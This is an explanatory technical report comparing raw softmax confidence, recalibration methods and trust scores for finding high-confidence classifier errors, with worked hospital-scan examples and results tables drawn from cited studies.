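# Catching high-confidence errors: raw confidence, recalibration and trust scores compared

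## What are calibration, selective prediction and high-confidence errors?

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers built by machine learning also output a probability for every class, and users tend to treat the largest one as a measure of how much to trust the answer. A classifier is well calibrated if this probability matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Selective prediction is the problem of choosing when a system should withhold its answer and pass the case to a person. High-confidence errors are wrong answers given with a large probability, and they are a problem for both calibration and selective prediction.

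Suppose a hospital runs such a classifier on chest scans, and radiologists reread every scan on which the largest probability is below 0.90. One patient has an early tumour, but the classifier outputs "no cancer" with probability 0.97, so nobody rereads the scan. If the classifier had made the same mistake with probability 0.60, a radiologist would have reread it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that "fail silently" in this way, and give the similar example of a diagnostic model that classifies hard examples with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, add that these mistakes are also the most likely to cause harm downstream, because later decisions depend on them.

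### Confidence

In a task with two classes, write p for the probability that the model gives to the positive class, here cancer. The model predicts cancer when p is at least 0.5 and "no cancer" otherwise. Its raw confidence is the probability of whichever class it predicts:

raw confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

A model that gives cancer a probability of 0.03 predicts "no cancer" with raw confidence 0.97. "Raw" means that nobody has adjusted the number after training.

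With more than two classes, a neural network first computes one unbounded number for each class, the logit z. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw confidence is the largest softmax output. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a raw confidence of 0.67, and raising the first logit from 2 to 5 lifts it to 0.98. Softmax uses an exponential function, which grows quickly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as one reason high values are so common. The formula does not make raw confidence match how often the model is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average raw confidence was 91%.

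A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction whose raw confidence is at or above a stated threshold. Cenacchi and colleagues set their main threshold at 0.90, so a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.93 counts as a high-confidence error, but it would not count if the threshold were 0.95.

### Calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The networks they tested were poorly calibrated, including a 110-layer image classifier whose average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute such overconfidence partly to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples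 correctly can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated.

Calibration describes groups of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model labels 1,000 scans with 0.97 confidence each, it gets about 30 of them wrong, and all of those are high-confidence errors. A hospital that knows the model is calibrated can estimate how many errors to expect, but can't tell from this which scans are mislabeled.

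The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin m a weight in proportion to its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two confidence bins. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The lower bin has 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Even with an ECE this small, the upper bin contains nine errors, three times as many as its average confidence implies.

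Two other measures grade every prediction separately. For two classes, let yᵢ be 1 if case i is positive and 0 if it is not, and let qᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the true class:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

The missed tumour, with p = 0.03 and y = 1, adds 0.94 to the Brier sum and 3.5 to the log-loss sum. A correct "no cancer" at the same confidence adds 0.0009 and 0.03. If the model had given cancer a probability of only 0.001, the Brier term would have risen to just under 1, while the log-loss term would have nearly doubled, to 6.9. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) notes that the Brier score has an upper bound and that log loss can be infinite. It considers log loss the better choice for high-stakes uses, where the quality of very high and very low probabilities matters most.

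Ferrer and Ramos also object to judging a classifier by its calibration at all. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class has perfect calibration. If 5% of patients have cancer, such a model gives every patient a 0.05 probability of cancer and predicts "no cancer" with confidence 0.95. Its ECE is zero, but its prediction for every patient who has cancer is a high-confidence error. The Brier score and log loss depend on both calibration and how well the model separates the classes, so Ferrer and Ramos recommend such measures for comparing systems. They would keep calibration measures for diagnosing faults during development.

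### Selective prediction

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. Chow (1957) derived an optimal system for recognising printed characters by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, where the right label is uncertain for inputs in that region, and novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. A low softmax output is a natural sign of ambiguity but a less dependable sign of novelty, as the 91% on random noise suggests.

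A selective predictor consists of a classifier, an acceptance score and a threshold. It outputs the classifier's answer when the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. For neural networks the simplest acceptance score is raw confidence, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the softmax response. Two quantities describe the result:

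coverage = answered cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answered cases

Six invented predictions are enough to show how these behave.

| Prediction | Raw confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right |
| B | 0.97 | wrong |
| C | 0.95 | right |
| D | 0.93 | right |
| E | 0.60 | wrong |
| F | 0.56 | wrong |

A system that answers all six has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 50%. With the threshold at 0.90, it answers A to D, so coverage falls to 67% and selective risk to 25%. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for every threshold. Raising the threshold further increases the risk here, although people normally expect risk to fall as coverage falls. At 0.94 the system answers A, B and C, and a third of its answers are wrong. At 0.96 it answers only A and B, and half are wrong. Risk rises because each of these increases removes a correct answer and keeps the single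 high-confidence error.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes an ordering in one number without fixing a threshold. For errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. The six predictions form nine pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Raw confidence orders seven of these pairs correctly, but it ranks the wrong prediction B above the right predictions C and D, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The AUROC for classes instead measures how well p separates patients with cancer from patients without it. Cenacchi and colleagues use the AUROC for classes to choose their classifiers and a separate AUROC to judge how well a score finds high-confidence errors.

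Where should the threshold lie? Chow's rule answers in terms of cost: abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the general form, in which the system compares the expected loss on each input with a fixed price for rejection. If every error costs the same, the rule becomes a threshold on the probability of being right:

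abstain when 1 − P(right) > cost of abstaining / cost of an error

Suppose a missed tumour costs the hospital 20 times as much as a second reading. The system should then abstain whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. It would accept the "no cancer" prediction at 0.97, since the stated probability implies an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 second readings. But if predictions at 0.97 are right only 85% of the time, the expected cost is 0.15 × 20 = 3 second readings, and the system should have abstained. Applying Chow's rule to miscalibrated probabilities therefore leads to bad decisions.

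Correct calibration also has a limit here, which Ferrer and Ramos explain. For a perfectly calibrated model, decisions of this kind are the best anyone can make from the model's output alone, but a rule that also examines the input may do better. For example, two scans can both score 0.97 when one resembles thousands of healthy scans in the training set and the other resembles a handful of early tumours. No function of the score can separate them, because the score is the same for both.

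Not every application can quantify the harm of an error. A hospital may prefer to cap selective risk and answer as many cases as it can, or to fix coverage and minimize the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both goals lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below a cut-off and rejects those above it. The acceptance score then only has to rank inputs correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same point in defence of the softmax response, which may rank cases well even though some critics reject it as a probability.

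### Probabilities, rankings and confident errors

Confidence thus serves three tasks: giving correct probabilities, ranking all errors below correct answers, and finding the errors among confident predictions. Researchers often treat success at one as a sign of success at another. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) dispute a belief they describe as common, that better calibration improves selective prediction. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) observe that a selective predictor may raise average accuracy and still accept wrong predictions made with high confidence. They also show why a correct probability can matter even when the predicted class is right. For a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is the more likely outcome, but the 30% risk could still change the patient's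 care.

Scoring the six predictions in the table above in three ways can show how the tasks differ. The first score is raw confidence, the table's first column of numbers. The second is a constant 0.50, the share of the six predictions that are right. The third is an invented outside score, which is not a probability and ranks the predictions E, F, A, C, D, B from most to least trustworthy. The ECE here uses two bins, one for predictions scored at or above 0.90 and one for the rest.

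| Score | ECE | AUROC, all six | AUROC, the four at or above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Constant 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outside score | does not apply | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Raw confidence gives poor probabilities. The four confident predictions average 0.96, but only three of them are right, and the other two average 0.58, though both are wrong. Raw confidence ranks errors fairly well over the whole set, but almost entirely because of E and F, two errors that any reviewer would have checked anyway. Of the seven pairs of right and wrong predictions that it orders correctly, six include E or F. Among the four confident predictions, it does worse than chance, because B, the one error, has a higher value than two of the three right answers. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between predictions. The outside score ranks E and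 F highest, so it would be a bad acceptance score for the whole set. But a reviewer who used it to check only the confident predictions, starting with the least trustworthy, would open B first.

The hospital needs that last ability. Its radiologists already reread every scan with confidence below 0.90, and they have time to check only some of the scans above it. A detector is more useful to them if it has higher capture, which is the fraction of all high-confidence errors that falls within the predictions they can check.

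This report compares three ways to detect high-confidence errors. Raw confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction, and the lower it is, the more suspect the prediction. Validation-selected recalibration adjusts that probability with a calibrator, a function fitted on held-out labelled data. Engineers compare several calibrators on validation data and keep the best. A trust score compares the input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from those of the nearest other class.

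## How well does raw confidence find errors?

Raw confidence is the easiest of the three detectors to use. A classifier already computes it with each prediction, so a hospital that ranks scans by raw confidence needs no extra labelled data, no second model and no access to the training scans. A more demanding method is only worth using if it finds more errors, and researchers have had trouble showing that their methods do.

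Hendrycks and Gimpel made the largest softmax output the standard baseline for error detection. They trained ordinary classifiers on a range of tasks and measured how well this raw confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions on test data. Six of their tasks are listed here.

| Task | Test error | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
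| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Parts of speech in news text | 3.7% | 71% | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 69% | 0.89 |

The digit classifier was more confident in its errors than the other classifiers were in theirs, but its errors were the easiest to find because it was even more confident in its right answers. When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. Precision on the digits averaged 48% across the different numbers of errors a reviewer might want to find, compared with 1.7% for flagging at random.

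### Attempts to beat it

Many researchers have since proposed replacement scores, but most tested them against only a few others. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that four research communities were working on the same problem with different tests. They tested 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, across six image datasets. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds. AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. If it depended on the ranking alone, a method could score well by making the classifier produce more mistakes that are easy to spot.

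Three of the other scores need special training. ConfidNet is an extra network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an added option to abstain, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains it to output a separate confidence value. Jaeger and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network 50 times with random units switched off and averages the softmax outputs. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) for the convolutional networks on test images from the same source as the training images.

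| Score | Wildlife cameras | Object groups | Tumour slides | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Softmax averaged by dropout | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |

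Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. But their baseline includes the dropout average, which runs the network 50 times and did better than raw confidence on all six datasets. Raw confidence beat the three specially trained scores on wildlife cameras, object groups and CIFAR-100. On tumour slides, the closest of the six to the hospital's problem, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers did better, with at most half the AURC of raw confidence. Results on the slides varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues did ten runs instead of the usual five.

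Another score tested was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. With vision transformers, it did worse than raw confidence on all six datasets, and its advantages appeared mostly on images from classes the model had never seen.

A second benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. Relative error here is a method's error rate on the cases it answered, divided by the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. On tasks with more than two classes, raw confidence had an average relative error of 0.197 at 99% coverage and 0.127 at 70%. One of the weakest methods, which learns to predict the classifier's loss, averaged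 0.256 at both coverages, so abstaining on more cases did not reduce its error.

An ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose softmax confidences are averaged, had the best average rank at every coverage. Its relative error was 0.182 at 99% coverage and 0.117 at 70%. But 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable at the top, and Pugnana and colleagues warn against claiming that any of the newer methods is superior. In some tests, the ensemble did significantly worse when they ranked its predictions by entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) instead of average confidence.

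Special methods have gained little over raw confidence, and *Towards Better Selective Classification* attributes their apparent advantage to training. Methods that add an abstention output or a selection network tend to produce a classifier that generalizes better, but ranking its predictions by its own class scores works better than using the added output or network. If this is right, an engineer can keep the improved classifier and rank its predictions by raw confidence.

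More recent work has not settled the question. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) report that a score based on the model's behaviour during training beats earlier methods on typical benchmarks. Computing it requires copies of the network from different stages of training, which the user of a finished model may not have. Also in 2025, Rabanser and Papernot compared raw confidence with three alternatives on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks ranked errors best, while temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, hardly helped. Across these studies, the recurring improvement comes from averaging several softmax outputs, which requires training several networks or running one many times.

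### Distance from a perfect ordering

A score can beat its rivals and still miss many errors. Rabanser and Papernot therefore compare each score with a perfect ordering, which answers every case the classifier gets right before any case it gets wrong. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on all cases and c the coverage:

perfect accuracy(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

gap(c) = perfect accuracy(c) − achieved accuracy(c)

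Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, so a = 0.9. If its scans were perfectly ordered, it would answer 800 at a coverage of 0.80 and get them all right. At 0.95, its answers would include 50 errors, and its accuracy would be 900/950, or 0.947. If the classifier is actually right on 768 of the 800 scans with the highest raw confidence, its accuracy at 0.80 coverage is 0.96. The gap from the perfect ordering is 0.04, or 32 errors on scans that would otherwise have been left for the radiologists. Averaging this gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC.

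Rabanser and Papernot propose an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + leftover slack

Label noise is the chance that even the best possible classifier would be wrong, averaged over the answered cases. Some scans, for example, are ambiguous to even the best reader. The term for model limits is meant to capture how far the actual classifier falls short of that best one. Ranking error is based on the true probability that the classifier is right about each input. It is the average of this probability over the best possible selection of inputs, minus its average over the inputs that the score selects. Sampling error comes from testing on a finite number of cases and shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many test cases halve it. The leftover slack covers imperfect training, changes in the data after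 deployment, badly placed thresholds and ties between scores.

The paper presents this as a decomposition, and its short proof equates the gap with the sum of the first three terms, but that equality does not hold. In the proof, the quantity labelled as model limits is the average difference between the probability of being right and actually being right, which is always zero. The longer proof includes the false claim that a classifier with accuracy a must be certain to be right on at least a fraction a of inputs. That fraction can be at most a. For example, a classifier with a 90% chance of being right on each scan has an accuracy of 0.9 but is certain to be right on none of them.

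The formula can fail even as an upper limit on the gap. For example, a classifier might label every scan "cancer" when half the scans certainly show no cancer and the rest have even odds of showing it. Its overall accuracy is 25%, so at 25% coverage a perfect ordering would be right every time. If the score ranks the certain mistakes first, the system is wrong every time and the gap is 1. Label noise on the answered scans is zero, because a good classifier would get them all right, and ranking error is 0.5. The model-limits term should make up the difference, but it compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the patient has cancer. These are the same for a classifier that always predicts cancer, so the term is zero and the formula gives a limit of 0.5, below the actual gap of 1.

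A simpler split is exact. Let best accuracy(c) be the accuracy from ranking inputs by their true probability of being right. Then, leaving sampling error aside:

gap(c) = [perfect accuracy(c) − best accuracy(c)] + ranking error(c)

If the best possible accuracy in the example of 1,000 scans were 0.98 at a coverage of 0.80, no score computed from the scan could remove 16 of the 32 errors. A better score could remove the other 16, as well as slack that comes from ties. Reducing the rest of the gap takes a better classifier or more informative inputs, such as a sharper scan. The five terms are still a useful checklist of causes, although Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that they interact, since a larger model often improves both accuracy and ranking.

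Their experiments varied two of these causes. On an artificial task with two interlocking crescents of points, selective prediction became less accurate as they increased the overlap between the crescents. Logistic regression, which is limited to a straight boundary, had a larger gap than a small neural network. On photographs, the gap was larger for images whose human labellers disagreed more, and a simple convolutional network had a larger gap than two deeper ones.

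Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 language models on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. But a model that makes fewer errors usually has a lower excess AURC even if its AUROC stays the same, so these figures reflect accuracy as well as how well confidence ranks the answers. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, which groups hard questions with ambiguous ones.

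Another of their experiments bears more directly on ranking error. They trained a small network to predict, from an image classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was wrong. As the classifier trained, the small network's advantage over raw confidence barely grew on CIFAR-10 but grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 196 car models. Some of that advantage may come from correcting overconfident probabilities without changing how predictions are ranked, though a large advantage remained after temperature scaling. So on harder tasks, the features probably contain information about errors that raw confidence lacks.

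### Errors at the top of the scale

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, built a classifier that recognises 120 plant conditions and compressed it into a format for phones. The compressed model was right on 98.46% of 16,363 test images, which left 252 errors. Of these, 82 had a raw confidence above 0.95, including 18 above 0.99, and none were above 0.999. If people checked only the predictions at 0.95 or below, they would miss about a third of the errors. The absence of errors above 0.999 would mean little if few predictions scored that high, and these counts don't show how many did.

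Ahmed and Abbas also chose confidence thresholds on validation data and reported coverage and accuracy at each. Their percentages imply the following counts of errors for a team that reviews the least confident images first.

| Images reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 157 | 95 |
| 5.2% | 201 | 51 |
| 10.1% | 205 | 47 |
| 20.3% | 210 | 42 |

Reviewing the roughly 5% of images with the lowest raw confidence finds 80% of the errors, an excellent result for a score the model already produces. Extending the review to 20% adds about 2,470 images and finds nine more errors. Picking the same number at random from the unreviewed images would find about eight. The comparison is rough because there are so few errors, but between 5% and 20%, raw confidence did little better than chance.

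Raw confidence was still a good guide to errors just above 0.95, but not further up the scale. The 5% review left 51 errors, fewer than the 82 with confidence above 0.95. If the images were in the same order in both analyses, the review must have extended past 0.95 and found 31 of those 82 errors among the 500 or so images just above it. The other 51 were spread among more than 15,000 images.

AUROC can be high in spite of this, because most of the pairs it counts are easy, as they were among the six invented predictions. Fix a threshold for high confidence. Let u be the share of right predictions above it and w the share of errors above it. Let A_low and A_high be the AUROC computed separately among predictions below and above the threshold. Then:

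AUROC = (1 − w) × [u + (1 − u) × A_low] + w × u × A_high

Every error below the threshold ranks below every correct prediction above it. Suppose 95% of correct predictions but only 10% of errors lie above the threshold, and A_low is 0.7. If confidence orders the predictions above the threshold at random, A_high is 0.5, yet the overall AUROC is still 0.93, the same as Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure for CIFAR-10. A score that ordered those predictions perfectly would raise it only to 0.98. A_high, the part that matters to the hospital, therefore has little effect on the overall AUROC.

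A_high may be low because a mistake and a right answer can get the same raw confidence, as with the two scans that scored 0.97. Pugnana and colleagues describe this as the main concern about using softmax confidence.

Rounding can also erase differences that the logits contain. Computers usually store softmax outputs as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent most values extremely close to 1, so many confident predictions are rounded to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of cases for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for errors was 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit precision before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant to keep the outputs away from 1.

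## Can recalibration change which errors are found?

When people review the plant classifier's least confident images first, the errors they miss are scattered among more than 15,000 confident predictions. Recalibration is the easiest thing to try next, because it needs only some labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It can lower a confidence of 0.97 to 0.85 if such predictions are right only 85% of the time. But reviewers find more errors for the same work only if recalibration changes which predictions they review first, and most calibrators change this very little.

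### How calibrators work

An engineer usually fits a calibrator by choosing the parameters that give the lowest log loss on the held-out examples. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks, has one parameter, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

softmax(z / T)ₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and dividing them by a temperature below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same because the largest logit is still the largest.

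Several other calibrators work on two classes. They are easiest to write with the log-odds ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)) and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling, from 1999, has two parameters:

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(aℓ + b)

The slope a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and the intercept b moves every prediction towards the same class. With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, has one slope that matters most near 0 and another that matters most near 1, so it can shrink high probabilities and leave low ones almost alone:

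beta calibration: p′ = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c), with a and b at least 0

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that it never falls. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, it chooses the values m(pᵢ) that

minimize Σᵢ (m(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², with m(pᵢ) ≤ m(pⱼ) whenever pᵢ ≤ pⱼ

The algorithm sorts the examples by p and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, until the values never fall. The result is a staircase. Histogram binning also produces steps, but the engineer sets their edges in advance:

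histogram binning: p′ = positive examples in the bin / all examples in the bin

All these two-class methods can also recalibrate raw confidence directly, if the engineer uses "right" and "wrong" as the two classes.

For larger numbers of classes, vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept. Dirichlet calibration goes further and uses a matrix W to mix the log probabilities of all the classes:

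vector scaling: replace each logit zₖ with wₖzₖ + bₖ, then apply softmax

Dirichlet calibration: softmax(W ln p + b)

With 1,000 classes, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling fits 2,000 and Dirichlet calibration fits about a million, so the last two can easily overfit a small validation set. They can also change the predicted class. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using either method, or histogram binning, for selective prediction. They cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which all three lowered the AUROC for detecting errors.

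### Why the order usually stays the same

Let φ be a calibrator that acts on raw confidence and is strictly increasing, so that a higher input always gives a higher output. For any two predictions with raw confidences c₁ and c₂:

if c₁ > c₂, then φ(c₁) > φ(c₂)

if c₁ = c₂, then φ(c₁) = φ(c₂)

Recalibration with a strictly increasing map keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. A radiologist with time for 200 scans opens the same 200 before and after recalibration. AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and capture also stay the same, however much the ECE improves. Temperature scaling for two classes is a strictly increasing map, and so is Platt scaling of the raw confidence if its slope is positive.

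### When the order changes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling is no longer a function of raw confidence alone. Write gⱼ for the lead of the largest logit over the logit of rival class j. Then, summing over the rivals:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ / T))

Two predictions with the same top logit show what this allows.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
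| 3, 1, −10 | 0.881 | 0.730 |
| 3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.892 | 0.670 |

The prediction in the top row has one close rival, with a logit 2 lower, and another 13 lower, which hardly counts. The other prediction has two rivals, each 2.8 lower. Raising T gives more weight to rivals further back, and once T passes about 1.15, the two moderate rivals together count for more than the single close one. The ranking depends only on the lead over the nearest rival at very low temperatures, and on the lead over the average logit at very high ones.

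Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example, but they argue that a swap requires finely tuned logits and so affects very few inputs. That is true of a swap at one exact temperature, but every pair of inputs whose confidences cross anywhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature ends up in a different order. There could be many such pairs, and experiments are needed to find out how many.

With two classes, recalibration can change how predictions rank by confidence if the calibrator treats the classes differently. For example, Platt scaling with a = 0.81 and b = −0.85 lowers most values of p, the predicted probability of cancer. If a scan has p = 0.94, the confidence of its "cancer" prediction falls from 0.94 to 0.80. If another has p = 0.07, its p falls to 0.05, so the confidence of its "no cancer" prediction rises from 0.93 to 0.95 and now ranks above the first. The ranking changes even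 though the map is strictly increasing in p, because confidence is max(p, 1 − p), which is high at both ends of the scale.

This reordering is useful if "cancer" predictions are less reliable than "no cancer" predictions at the same raw confidence. But it leaves the "no cancer" predictions in the same order relative to each other, so it can't help the radiologists find which of those scans contain a tumour. The calibrator also moves any p between 0.50 and 0.74 below 0.50. If the hospital applied its usual cut-off to the new probabilities, those predictions would switch from "cancer" to "no cancer", and a comparison of error detectors would then involve two different sets of errors.

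Isotonic regression changes the order by creating ties. Four of the invented predictions in the earlier table were confident: D (0.93, right), C (0.95, right), B (0.97, wrong) and A (0.99, right). Fitting isotonic regression to whether they were right first averages C and B to 0.50. Because this is below D's value of 1, all three are then averaged to 0.67, while A stays at 1. The AUROC among the four rises from 0.33 to 0.67, because a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. But a reviewer now has to either pick at random among B, C and D or break the tie with raw confidence, which restores the old order.

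Isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the data it was fitted to, because it merges only stretches of predictions whose order was no better than chance. On new data, the order within those stretches may be useful, and merging destroys it. Histogram binning merges predictions whether or not their order was useful, and a single bin from 0.90 to 1 would give all four predictions the value 0.75. With narrower bins, a bin of more confident predictions can even receive a lower value than the bin below it. Rabanser and Papernot first describe both methods as preserving the order exactly and later warn that binning destroys it within bins. Only the warning is correct, because the proof requires a strictly increasing map.

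Engineers can also fit a separate calibrator for each predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label Calibration and Multiclass-to-binary Reductions*, call the goal top-label calibration:

P(right | confidence = t, predicted class = k) = t, for every t and k

A model might make 1,000 "healthy" predictions at 0.95 confidence, of which 10 are wrong, and 200 "pneumonia" predictions at 0.97, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer who has time for 200 checks and starts with the lowest raw confidence would open only "healthy" predictions and find about two errors. Using a separate calibrator for each class would change the confidences to 0.99 and 0.80, and the same 200 checks would find all 40 errors among the "pneumonia" predictions. But each calibrator needs enough validation examples of its class, and these are hard to get for rare diseases.

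Multicalibration goes beyond predicted classes and requires probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups of inputs, such as scans from one type of machine. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that links multicalibration to failure predictors, which are models trained to predict another model's mistakes. A failure predictor can substantially outdo the classifier's own probabilities only if those probabilities are wrong within some group that the predictor's inputs can identify. Correcting the probabilities for such a group reorders predictions, but identifying its members usually requires the input or the classifier's internal representation of it. The result is a feature-aware score, closer to a trust score than to temperature scaling.

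### Does better calibration help find errors?

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting errors. But most of the methods they tested act during training, so they produce a different network instead of recalibrating a finished one.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class, here from 1 to 0.95, and divides the remainder among the other classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high probability. CS-KD penalizes differences between the predictions for images of the same class, and an L1 penalty discourages large logits. The table shows results for a 110-layer network. "Errors accepted" is the share of errors that pass a confidence threshold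 set to accept 95% of correct predictions, so lower is better.

| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Errors accepted, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 45.0% | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2% | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8% | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9% | 0.842 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 44.0% | 0.840 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 45.7% | 0.827 |

Every method lowered the AUROC for error detection, even though mixup cut the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss cut it to 1.6%. But three of the five methods led to slightly fewer accepted errors than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and mixup did so on all four architectures tested there.

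The ranking of the accepted errors reconciles the two columns. The figures imply that, under ordinary training, roughly 79% to 86% of the correct predictions ranked above the average accepted error. Mixup reduced this to between 68% and 75%, and label smoothing to between 60% and 66%. These methods therefore accepted about as many errors as ordinary training, or slightly fewer, but ranked them higher. That makes them a worse choice for a hospital mainly concerned with errors at the top of the confidence scale.

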